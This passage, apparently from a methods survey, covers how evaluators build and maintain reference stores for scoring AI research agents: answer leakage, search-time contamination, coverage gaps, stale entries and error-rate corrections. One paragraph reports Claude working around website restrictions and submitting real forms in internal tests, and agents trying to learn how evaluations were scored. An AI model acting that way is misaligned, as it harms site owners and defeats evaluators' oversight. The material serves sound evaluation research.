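One of these asks what discount the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics for poor service. The contract record shows 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The customer opened such tickets in four months, which would make 20%, but the limit reduces it to 15%.

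This example shows why an evaluator can't always fill the reference store by copying the field with the right name. Copying the contract record would make 0% count as correct. An agent that answers 0% has probably missed the call, and one that answers 20% has probably found the promise but ignored the limit. Neither has necessarily invented anything. The output should have separate fields for the promised rate, the limit and the number of months, so that the evaluator can tell these errors apart more reliably.

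The best of 12 agents answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts at the new questions. Four of the six models were correct in at most 6 of 24 attempts with either of the two agent programs. All eight questions concern the same generated company, so the results may differ for other companies.

A store can also record who may see each fact and from what date. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of asking whether an employee, Morgan, could have known by 5 March that a customer might leave. A report from 12 March mentions the risk, but Morgan couldn't have read it by 5 March. An agent that relies on this report may state a true fact about the customer and still answer the question about Morgan wrongly.

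GroundEval checks both the answer and the evidence that the agent opened. In one case, two judge models scored a plausible response at least 0.85, but GroundEval gave it zero because the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. That zero doesn't show whether the answer was true, so a field check should record truth and permission separately.

The software drafts its requirements from a recorded run of an agent, and a reviewer then corrects the draft. If the reviewer misses a mistake, other agents could be judged against the first agent's habits. It is safer to write the requirements before looking at any agent's work.

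### How a hidden store leaks

The simplest way for a reference store to leak is for someone to publish it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped a public programming benchmark because of flawed tests and because material from the benchmark had leaked into training. For a table, the effect of a leak depends on the field. A model that learned K2's height from a published reference store still knows the height. But if it also learned the difference in height between K2 and Everest from that store, a correct answer no longer shows that it can subtract.

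An evaluator can add a few invented mountains to the store to test whether a model has seen a copy of it. If the model gives their exact heights in a closed-book test, it almost certainly has.

A question's wording can also give away the answer. In GroundEval, the language model that words the questions never sees the correct answers, and a program rejects any question that contains the answer or a document's identifier. These safeguards complement the audit in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, in which Tian and colleagues checked their task files for leaks.

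Agents can also find the answers while searching the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), benchmark answers reach the web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, and then appear in search results. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for leaked test answers in the logs of three agents from the search company Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, for about 3.4% of questions. When the researchers blocked the site and repeated the affected questions from this and two other tests, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, a leak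 affecting 3.4% of questions would raise the overall score by only about half a point.

Rerunning the leaked questions matters because they may be easier than the rest. A check of Claude Opus 4.6's best BrowseComp run flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

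Contamination can be much more common on older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. The agent retrieved both the question and the answer for 24% of items from a set of Indian medical entrance exams, but for less than 3% of items from a US licensing exam.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The 4% seems to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions for which no search returned a suspicious link (20.8%). But a suspicious link may not contain the answer, and the agent retrieved the answer for only 3 of the 149 questions. Those three could have added at most two percentage points, unless the detection method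 missed other cases.

A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily mean a large gain either. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from the US exam. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so it could have answered nearly all of them without searching.

For tables of facts, evaluators need to distinguish the source of a fact from a copy of the test. An agent that finds K2's height in an encyclopedia has done its job, even if the evaluator took the height from the same page, but one that finds the evaluator's finished table has skipped the research. In Wang and colleagues' study, one commercial agent had no leaks on the US exam but a 78% leak rate on questions based on medical abstracts. In an ordinary research task, finding the right abstract would often be a success.

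A fixed collection of documents makes leaks easier to prevent because the evaluator can inspect everything the agent may read. *BrowseComp-Plus* replaces live search with a collection that people have checked, which also allows fair comparisons of search tools. With the same documents, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions using a basic keyword search and 70.1% using a better search tool. But a fixed collection can't test how an agent copes with the changing and often unreliable web.

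Live access also carries risks for other people. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, and that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. In August 2026, METR, which independently evaluates AI models, found that agents had also tried to learn how evaluations were scored. The evaluator should therefore keep the store and the scoring program on a system the agent can't reach.

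Even if nobody can open the store, the scores may reveal its contents. Suppose a table has 100 yes-no fields, and developers see only the total number correct. They can submit one table, then change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. After 101 submissions, they know every answer. If they saw a verdict on each field, they would know all 100 answers after the first submission.

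Developers who score an agent repeatedly can also inflate its results by accident. Suppose they test 20 versions that each have a 70% chance of getting any field right. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will typically score about 79% on a table of 100 fields by luck alone. Reporting that score would suggest an improvement that doesn't exist.

In the live test of ATLAS, Choi and colleagues told the agent after each plan which constraints it had violated, and its pass rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9% over three turns. The feedback was meant to resemble a traveller asking for changes, and the agent still had to find a better plan, so the gain is legitimate. But the final rate measures how well the agent corrects mistakes that someone has pointed out, and is a weaker measure of how well it plans alone.

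Evaluators can limit these leaks by giving developers detailed verdicts on one store and using another for the final score. This is easy with simulated companies, because a new seed produces a new store. But the seed must stay secret. The generator in Era by Eon always builds the same company from the same settings, so anyone with the software and the seed could recreate the data and compute the answers.

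## What if the reference store does not cover a field?

Stores of real facts have gaps. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small store about Marie Curie. It lists two of her awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, but not her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If an agent's table of her awards includes the chemistry prize, the evaluator has to decide what the missing entry means.

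### Three ways to read a missing entry

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the store is false, while under the open-world assumption its truth is unknown. The partial completeness assumption lies between them. If the store has at least one value for an entity's property, the evaluator assumes that the store has all of them, and if the store has none, the truth is unknown. The table applies each rule to the same five statements.

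| Agent's statement about Curie | In reality | Closed world | Open world | Partial completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Won the Nobel Prize in Physics | True | Match | Match | Match |
| Won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | True | Contradiction | Not covered | Contradiction |
| Was an Australian citizen | False | Contradiction | Not covered | Contradiction |
| Was married to Pierre Curie | True | Contradiction | Not covered | Not covered |
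| Was born in Paris | False | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |

If the store lists Warsaw as a person's birthplace, an answer of Paris contradicts it under every rule, because a person has only one birthplace. A mountain's height also has only one correct value. The choice of rule matters when a property can have several values or when the store has no value for it.

A closed-world check, which treats anything missing from the store as false, would mark Curie's chemistry prize as an invented row, although she won it. Razniewski and colleagues put the number of her awards at 37, and the store holds two of them (5.4%). An agent that listed all 37 correctly would therefore have a measured precision of 5.4%.

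The mistake also distorts the diagnosis. Suppose the table also has a field for the number of awards, and the agent writes 37. Recomputing the count gives 2 from the store but 37 from the agent's own list. Under the sorting rule, this counts as false facts followed by a valid inference. A gap in the store therefore tends to inflate the count of invented facts rather than reasoning failures.

The open-world assumption avoids these false accusations, but it keeps an evaluator from rejecting some absurd statements. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a store with 500 songs by Bob Dylan. An evaluator who follows the open-world assumption has to answer "maybe" when asked whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, unless the store names another composer.

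The best rule depends on the property. Closed-world reading suits a company's list of its own employees. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) adds that someone who isn't recorded as the president of any country most likely isn't one. Partial completeness works well for properties that everyone has and that take one or a few values, such as a birthplace. It can still fail for citizenship, since Curie was also a Russian and a French citizen. It is harder to tell whether a list of spouses is complete. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that predicts completeness from several clues, and it did well on nine of ten properties but not on marriages.

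Recording which lists are complete is safer. If a note marks the store's list of Curie's eight advisees as complete, a ninth name contradicts the store, but an award missing from the store could still be real. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), a doctoral thesis, describes such notes as applying the closed-world assumption to part of a database and the open-world assumption to the rest. Some public sources already contain such notes. The film database IMDb, for example, marks some cast lists as complete.

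If no note states a list's coverage, an evaluator can estimate it by comparing the list with another one, as biologists do when they estimate fish populations by mark and recapture. Suppose the store has 100 airports, and a separate source has 80, of which 60 are also in the store. The store then covers about 60/80, or 75%, of all airports, which suggests a total of about 133. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, but large airports are likely to be on both, so the true coverage is probably lower.

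A program should apply the chosen rule, because language models often fail to. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested six models on 320 small cases, asking about each one under three rules: open world, closed world, and a rule that closes only the properties declared complete. In one case, a software service needs deployment approval, and the record doesn't mention any. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all questions correctly, but in the 192 cases where the answer could depend on the rule, it got all three versions right only 77.4% of the time. When the prompt had declared the missing property complete, Mistral Medium 3.5 correctly answered "false" only 57.0% of the time, often answering "unknown" instead. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes, so the cases seem clear.

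### How much error can the gaps hide?

Suppose an output has 200 fact fields, of which 140 match the store, 20 contradict it and 40 are not covered. If all 40 uncovered values are true, 20 of the 200 fields are false, or 10%. If all 40 are false, 60 fields are false, or 30%. With c contradictions and u uncovered fields out of N, and a store whose own entries are right,

c/N ≤ false share ≤ (c + u)/N.

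The gap between the two limits is u/N, the share of fields that the store doesn't cover. A longer table with the same coverage doesn't narrow the gap.

If we leave out the uncovered fields, 20 of the remaining 160 values are false, or 12.5%. That rate applies to the whole output only if uncovered fields are false as often as covered ones. Suppose a second agent also outputs 200 fields, but only 6 are uncovered, and 24 of the other 194 are false. Its rate among covered fields is 12.4%, so the two agents look about equally accurate. But between 12% and 15% of the second agent's whole output must be false, while for the first agent it could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

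Checking some of the uncovered fields by hand narrows the range. Suppose the evaluator picks 20 of the first agent's 40 uncovered fields at random and finds that 8 are false. If the other 20 are false at the same rate, 16 of the 40 are false, which makes 36 false fields in all, or 18%.

The evaluator now has 28 false fields (20 contradictions and 8 from the audit) and 20 unchecked ones, so the false share of the whole output must be between 14% and 24%, which rules out 12.5%.

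Sampling theory narrows the range further. If p is the false share in the sample and n the number of fields checked, the standard error of p is

√[(1 − n/u) · p(1 − p)/(n − 1)],

where the first factor reflects that the evaluator has checked half of all the uncovered fields. With p = 0.4, n = 20 and u = 40, this is about 0.079, or 1.6 percentage points of the whole output. An exact calculation, which suits such a small sample better, gives a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 23 false values among the 40. The false share of the whole output is then between 15% and 21.5%.

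These calculations require a random sample. An evaluator who checks whichever fields are easiest to look up will mostly pick well-documented facts and probably find too few errors. Some sampled fields may also have no clear answer. If 8 of the 20 are false and another 3 are unclear, the evaluator should calculate the estimate twice, which gives 18% if all three are counted as true and 21% if all three are counted as false.

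### Are uncovered fields false more often?

In the example, 40% of the audited fields were false, compared with 12.5% of the covered ones. The numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect a difference in that direction. People write less about obscure entities, so stores have less on them, and models have seen less about them in training. Calderon and colleagues found that even strong models have more trouble recalling rare facts than common ones when they have stored both.

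Real reference stores have large and uneven gaps. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) examined the entries for 6.5 million people as of 6 August 2026. About 80% listed a sex or gender, 38% a citizenship, 36% a birthplace and 1.2% an ethnicity. These figures leave out people with no entry. Only 2.5% of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify were rural, compared with 27.4% in a worldwide baseline, though the difference also reflects who becomes well known.

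Kronk tested and rejected the hypothesis that values are missing completely at random. For birthplace and citizenship, the gaps seemed to depend on other recorded traits. An evaluator could partly correct for such gaps by comparing uncovered people with covered people who are similar, for example in how many Wikipedia pages they have. For ethnicity and sexual orientation, the gaps seemed to depend on the missing value itself, although the available data can't prove this. Comparing similar people can't correct for gaps of that kind. The gaps also may not close on their own, because Wikidata's editors tend not to work on under-represented entities, according to earlier research cited in *Estimating Gender Completeness in Wikipedia* (2024).

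Researchers can find out what a store does not cover by prompting a model without fixing the topics in advance. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4o-mini in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* to build a database called GPTKB. They asked the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about every person, place and thing named in its answers, and continued for ten layers. This produced 101 million statements about 2.9 million entities.

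About 63% of the entities were missing from Wikidata, but a web search confirmed that 74% of all the entities existed. In the tenth layer, Wikidata had little more than 20% of the entities, while a web search could verify about 70%. A closed-world check against Wikidata would therefore have labeled nearly 80% of that layer's entities as invented, although most were real. Some properties, such as people's hobbies, had no counterpart in Wikidata, so a table column for such a property would be entirely uncovered.

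Confirming the statements was harder than confirming the entities. Search results supported 31% of the statements and contradicted 7%. Another 61% were plausible and 1% implausible. If the plausible and implausible statements are treated as unverified, the share of false statements could be anywhere from 7% to 69%.

The gap between what exists and what a checker can confirm is smaller for newer models. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge base built from GPT-5.1. In a sample of 1,000 of its entities, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata. Human checkers verified 90.5% of these missing entities and found no evidence for 4.6%, compared with 2.0% of entities overall. Entities that were missing from Wikidata and had no evidence therefore made up about 1.7% of the sample (36.8% × 4.6%), which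 is nearly all of the 2.0% without evidence. Absence from Wikidata is a reason to check an entity, but very weak evidence that the model invented it.

That comparison is about whether entities exist, not whether the facts about them are true. Some evidence on facts, from an earlier version, points the other way. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined GPTKB v1.5, which was built from GPT-4.1. Entities from deeper layers were less likely to be in Wikidata, but the accuracy of the statements stayed at about 75% across layers.

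This is the best evidence against assuming that uncovered facts are much worse, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for tables. The researchers checked 100 statements per layer, so each layer's figure could be off by about 8 percentage points. More importantly, the model chose which facts to state. It could mention an obscure village's country and leave out its population, but an agent with a population column has to write a number or leave a blank. Ghosh and colleagues also looked at 50 statements that they could not verify. In 32 of them, the value was wrong but usually related to the right answer. For example, one statement put William McKinley in the wrong congressional district of Ohio.

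In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tested prose instead of single statements. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and a judge model checked claims from a sample of them. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%. Precision is about 98% if the unsettled claims are left out, but the false share of all the claims could be from 1.2% to 31.7%, depending on how many of the unsettled ones are false.

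*LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes the model's main failure as "silence, not error". That is too generous, because the model did make the 30.5% of claims that lacked enough evidence to check, and some of them may well be false. The contradictions are also uncertain. In a balanced sample of 99 claims, the judge marked 33 as contradicted, but a human annotator marked only 24.

Wikipedia had articles on only 56.7% of the subjects that the model chose. For the rest, the judge used selected websites, which supported 57.6% of the claims, compared with 68.4% for subjects on Wikipedia. The difference could arise because models know less about obscure subjects, but it could also arise if the websites gave the judge less evidence, even if the model were just as accurate.

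### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to report "unknown" as a separate verdict. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) studies a similar problem in agents that answer questions by querying a database. Its checks compare each query with an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in the database and how they relate. A check passes an answer, flags it, or returns "unknown" if it lacks the evidence to decide. The paper counts unknown answers as unflagged and reports their share separately, which was 1.4–2.0% of real answers on a protein database.

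Their checks still applied a closed-world reading in other places, which caused many false alarms. With the ontology that the database's experts had written, the check flagged 18.9% of wrong answers and 16.8% of right ones. Two annotators examined 32 of the false alarms and agreed that 17 came from terms the ontology didn't declare and 11 from treating missing information as a violation. In a simplified example from the paper, an agent correctly looks up the population of Dublin, but the check flags the query because the ontology has no entry for "population".

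Returning "unknown" for undeclared terms would have prevented those 17 false alarms, but it would also have let some errors through, since flags for undeclared terms were right more often than random flags. "Unknown" verdicts also mean that an agent free to choose its rows can fill a table with obscure entities and get few contradictions, whether or not its values are true. The number of uncovered fields therefore has to appear next to the error rate.

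Another option is to ask only about facts that the store covers, which removes the uncertainty from the score but narrows what it describes. Requiring a recorded birthplace, for example, would exclude nearly two thirds of the people in Wikidata. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) criticised earlier studies for testing only popular subjects or facts that were already in a database. The restriction also can't be applied by an evaluator who can't know in advance which entities the agent will list, as happens when the agent has to find the rows itself. An invented store covers everything, but it can't be used to test what a model remembers about the real world.

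A human audit keeps the original task but takes time. If each field takes five minutes to look up, checking 20 of the 40 uncovered fields takes an hour and 40 minutes and leaves an interval of 15% to 21.5%. Checking all 40 takes twice as long and leaves no sampling error. The auditor may be unable to decide some statements, however long they spend. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 statements from GPT-4.1, in which 75 were correct and 14 incorrect. Most of the undecidable statements were partly incomprehensible.

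An evaluator who tests many agents can save work by adding each confirmed answer to the store. Lan and colleagues did this for the business tasks in *Table-as-Search*, such as finding merchants. They collected answers from commercial products, their own systems and human experts. Experts then checked the answers, added the correct ones to the reference and kept a second list of wrong ones. A merchant on neither list is unknown and needs a human check.

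Problems can arise when an evaluator skips that check for a later agent. Suppose agents A and B each list 30 merchants, 24 on each list qualify, and 12 of the qualifying merchants appear on both lists. If the evaluator has checked only A's answers, the store contains A's 24 qualifying merchants.

| Store contains | Precision of A | Precision of B | Recall of A | Recall of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
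| Only A's confirmed answers | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Confirmed answers from both | 80% | 80% | 67% | 67% |

The agents are equally good, but with the first store B appears to have invented 18 merchants instead of 6. Lan and colleagues avoided this bias among the systems they compared by including answers from both their own system and their baselines. A new agent that searches differently would still be at a disadvantage until someone checked its answers.

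The evaluator also has to confirm new answers with an independent source rather than rely on agreement between models. Veseli and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata with 90% precision. Without further checks, about 2.7 million of these would be false, and if a later model had learned the same falsehoods, its false answers would match the store.

Agent A's recall falls from 100% to 67% in the table although its answers haven't changed. Scores from different versions of the store are therefore not comparable, and the evaluator has to save every agent's original output and rescore them all whenever the store grows.

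## What if the reference store is out of date or wrong?

A store can have a value for every field and still mislead the evaluator, because some values may be out of date and others may never have been true. For example, the streaming-device maker Roku moved its headquarters from Los Gatos, California, to San Jose in 2019. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a test of how many rare facts models know, reports that Wikidata still listed Los Gatos. An evaluator who copied that entry would mark an agent wrong for correctly answering San Jose.

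### Old stores and old memories

| Who is out of date | Agent's answer | Store's entry | Verdict | The truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the store | San Jose | Los Gatos | Contradiction | The agent is right |
| Only the agent | Los Gatos | San Jose | Contradiction | The agent's answer used to be right |
| Both | Los Gatos | Los Gatos | Match | The agent is wrong, and so is the store |

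An agent that answers "Los Gatos" from memory is wrong about the present, but the model didn't make the answer up. It learned a fact that was true at the time, and a search for newer information could correct it. Counting the answer as an invented fact would suggest a different problem, that the model fills gaps in its knowledge with guesses.

A model's memory, like the reference store, has a rough cutoff date. Ghosh and colleagues looked at the dates in facts that GPT-4.1 produced from memory. In those facts, deaths dated to 2024 became much rarer from June, the model's reported training cutoff.

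Asking the model the same question again doesn't separate outdated facts from other firm false beliefs, because it tends to repeat its answer in both cases. Flagging answers the model is unsure of doesn't work well either. A filter of this kind, tested in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), missed an average of 55% of one kind of outdated answer. To recognise an outdated fact, the evaluator needs a record of what used to be true.

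### Putting dates on facts

Wikidata can record when a fact started and stopped being true. *AKEW* (2024), a test of methods for updating what models know, uses these dates to find facts that have changed, such as who the UK's prime minister is. If the store lists Los Gatos until 2019 and San Jose after that, an answer of Los Gatos contradicts the current entry but matches a former one, so the evaluator can record it as outdated.

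Elbadry and colleagues tested six small models on 1,342 facts about who holds a role or owns a company. They compared the models' answers with everyone Wikidata listed for each role in a snapshot from April 2026. Where the holder had changed since a model's cutoff, 14% to 48% of the wrong answers named a former holder, depending on the model. Llama 2, for example, gave Tuchel as the 2026 coach of Paris Saint-Germain, but the coach was Luis Enrique. The other wrong answers matched nobody in the records. Elbadry and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the models invented them, because the records may have gaps or the matching program may have missed another form of a name.

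Validity dates don't help if the store is out of date. Its entry for Los Gatos would have no end date, which could mean that Roku is still there or that nobody has recorded the move. Recording when someone last checked each entry would at least show which values to distrust.

Another remedy is to put the date in the question. Los Gatos will always be the right answer to where Roku had its headquarters in 2018, so later moves can't make the store wrong or produce a false match. An agent with an old memory may also be right, since the question isn't about the present. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) require every fact in FACTS Parametric, their closed-book test, either to be static, like the capital of France, or to have a date in the question, like the US president in 1995. For FACTS Search, in which models use a search engine, they kept a question only if three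 people judged that its answer was unlikely to change within five years.

Such rules depend on people noticing which facts can change. One published question in FACTS Parametric asks for the record of the boxer Cristian Mijares, and its answer of 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws will be wrong if he fights again.

Lists go out of date faster than single facts because one change makes a list wrong. If each of ten entries has a 2% chance of changing in a year, and the changes are independent, about 18% of lists will be out of date after a year. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of 9,045 questions with lists as answers, avoids this with questions about closed periods, such as which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024 instead of which ones exist.

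A question about 2018 can't show whether an agent knows the present, though, and many tables are useful only if they are current. For those tables, the evaluator can freeze a copy of the store and tell the agent to answer as of the snapshot date. An agent that gives a newer value has answered the wrong question, and an answer that matches the store is right for that date even if the world has since changed. If the agent doesn't know the date, the evaluator will more and more often mark newer agents' up-to-date answers as wrong. In a closed-book test, the snapshot date should also fall before the models' training cutoffs, or the test will penalise them for not knowing about events after those cutoffs.

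A frozen store keeps any entries that were already out of date when it was frozen. A snapshot of Wikidata taken in 2020 could still list Roku's old headquarters in Los Gatos. Refreshing a store doesn't guarantee current answers either. *PAT-Questions* (2024), a benchmark of questions about the present, updates its reference answers by rerunning its queries on Wikidata, so they are only as current as Wikidata.

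### How quickly do reference answers age?

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the questions whose answers can change from five popular factual benchmarks and looked up the current answers online in July 2025. SelfAware's reference answer for the most populous country, for instance, was still China, although India has overtaken it. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

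| Benchmark | Year | Questions with changeable answers | Share of these with an outdated reference | Outdated share of the whole benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

These shares are probably too high. When people checked 105 of the online lookups, about 90% were accurate, so a benchmark with no outdated answers could still appear about 10% outdated.

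The BoolQ figure also conflicts with the study's other results. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's changeable questions. If 63.8% of the reference answers were outdated, at least 41.6% of these questions (77.8 + 63.8 − 100) must have had both an outdated reference answer and a current answer from the model. The benchmark would have marked those answers wrong, but Jiang and colleagues report that this happened on only 17.1% of the questions. The study is good evidence that reference answers go out of date, but it doesn't establish exactly how many do.

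Even a small share of outdated entries can affect scores. TruthfulQA marked GPT-4o-mini's up-to-date answers wrong on 23% of the questions whose answers can change over time, which is 4.5% of all questions. A model with older knowledge would lose fewer points this way, so an old store can make a newer model look worse than its predecessor.

An agent that reads old documents can repeat their outdated facts and still match an equally old reference store. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and the passages date from about the same time as the reference answers. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the references, but with them it agreed with the references 12.2 points more often than with current facts.

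If nobody maintains a store, most of its answers may eventually be wrong. Researchers built many early benchmarks on Freebase, a public database that closed in 2015. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing* (2023) moved one of these benchmarks to Wikidata and reports that the answers to most of the questions had changed.

*WikiBigEdit* (2025) found more than 100,000 factual changes a month between Wikidata snapshots from February to July 2024. But a changed entry doesn't always mean that the world has changed. *MQuAKE* (2023) compared copies from April 2021 and April 2023 and found that most of the differences came from reorganisation, such as reclassifying the *Encyclopédie* from an encyclopedia to a written work. An evaluator who compares snapshots to find stale entries should therefore start with properties that change in the real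 world, such as heads of government.

### How many entries were never right?

The accuracy of Wikidata varies greatly with the type of fact. Li checked candidate questions about obscure entities against Wikipedia and primary sources.

| Type of fact | Share that passed | Typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where a river ends | 100% | None |
| Founding year | About 95% | Li's program picked the wrong date |
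| Founder | 75% | The entry names an organisation, not a person |
| Sculptor | About 70% | The entry names the foundry that cast the work |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The entry names the author of the story |
| Company headquarters | 25% | The entry gives an old address |

These rates seem to come from fewer than 100 manual checks across about a dozen types of fact, so any one of them could be far off. A question could also fail for being ambiguous, so the rates don't measure errors alone. For example, "Maritime Museum" could mean the one in Jakarta, San Diego or Greenwich.

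The reference store can be wrong even when the database it was built from is right. Wikidata correctly gives 1947 as the founding year of the George Eastman Museum, but Li's program extracted 1905, which may be the year the building was constructed. An evaluator should therefore check the finished store as well as the source.

YAGO, a cleaned-up subset of Wikidata, has rules limiting the kinds of values each property can take. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* cites 2020 research finding that these rules remove about 28% of Wikidata's statements, though the removed statements are not necessarily false. The paper's examples of bad entries include a politician whose party is "independent politician" and a scientist whose fellowship is listed as an award. Both values are in the wrong category, but the politician may well be independent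 and the scientist a fellow. Rules of this kind also miss many false values. They wouldn't catch Roku's old address, because Los Gatos is a valid place for a headquarters.

Careful checking by people can bring the error rate down to a few per cent. For *ListQA*, a second annotator reviewed every question, which led to corrections in 51% of them and the removal of another 10%. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then audited 481 of the finished questions and found errors in eight (1.7%, 95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%), mostly because of ambiguous wording. But they compared the answers with the Wikipedia tables behind the questions, so they couldn't detect errors in Wikipedia itself.

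Using a model as the auditor is cheaper, but many of the errors it reports may not be real. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, built a collection of facts and principles for judging models' reasoning. GPT-4o with web search checked about 4,000 of them and judged 232 to be false. The researchers re-checked a random 100 of the 232 by hand and confirmed that only 33 were false. GPT-4o had flagged the other 67 because of ambiguity, an overly strict judgement or a mistake.

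If the same share holds for all 232, about 77 statements are false, or 2% of those checked. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the collection is highly accurate, but they don't report a similar re-check of the roughly 3,700 statements that GPT-4o accepted. If 2% of those were false too, the number of false statements would almost double.

For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark drawn from long-running conversations, a model that had played no part in building the reference data audited all 1,533 items. In one part of the data, the researchers confirmed a defect in 34 of 40 flagged items and found none in 50 unflagged ones, though zero out of 50 is still compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. The auditor's first instructions had described some of the data incorrectly, and correcting them removed hundreds of flags.

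Automatic checks can also miss most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of scanned documents labelled by type. A full review of the test pages found that 11.8% had a wrong or doubtful label. An error-detection method had estimated this share at 2% to 6%, and it found at most 23% of the wrong labels.

### Correcting for a known error rate

An evaluator who knows how many entries are wrong can estimate the agent's true error rate. Let w be the share of store entries that are wrong, e the share of the agent's values that are false, and m the share of fields where the two disagree. Suppose that the agent is no more likely to err where the store is wrong, and that a false answer never happens to equal a wrong entry. The agent and store then match only when both are right, so

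1 − m = (1 − e)(1 − w), which gives e = (m − w)/(1 − w).

If 5% of the store's entries are wrong and 14.5% of the agent's fields disagree with the store, the agent's error rate e is (0.145 − 0.05)/0.95, or 10%. In a table of 1,000 fields, the agent gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The check flags all 100 wrong values, plus the 45 right values (5% of 900) whose store entries are wrong. So 45 of the 145 flags, or 31%, are false.

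The better the agent, the larger the unjust share becomes. The table keeps the store's error rate at 5%.

| Agent's true error rate | Fields that disagree | Unjust share of flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 24.0% | 17% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 83% |

If the reference store is wrong on 5% of fields, a perfect agent would disagree with it on those fields, and every flag would be false. A store accurate enough to find a weak agent's errors may therefore be useless for checking a strong agent.

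The result is also sensitive to w, which usually comes from a small audit. With the same 14.5% disagreement rate, the estimate of the agent's error rate is 11.9% if 3% of entries are wrong and 8.1% if 7% are. The correction applies only to the total and can't identify which 45 flags are unjust, so someone still has to examine individual cases to diagnose them.

Yes-no fields need a different formula, because two wrong answers always match. The agent and store then disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, and e = (m − w)/(1 − 2w).

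### When the agent and the store share a source

The correction assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to the store's, which is doubtful for public facts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) notes that Wikidata imports much of its content from Wikipedia, which is also common training material for models. Cheng and colleagues require a Wikipedia page to support every answer in FACTS Parametric because models have probably trained on it. This makes the test of recall fair, but a model may get credit for repeating an error it learned from Wikipedia. Hwang and colleagues used four language models to write their collection, so it may contain factual errors that the models under test share.

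Suppose 50 of a store's 1,000 entries are wrong, and the agent learned the same false values for 40 of them but the correct values for the other 10. It is also wrong on 95 of the remaining 950 fields. The agent has made 135 errors (13.5%), but only 105 fields disagree with the store (10.5%). The correction lowers the estimate to 5.8%, which is further from the true error rate than the uncorrected 10.5%.

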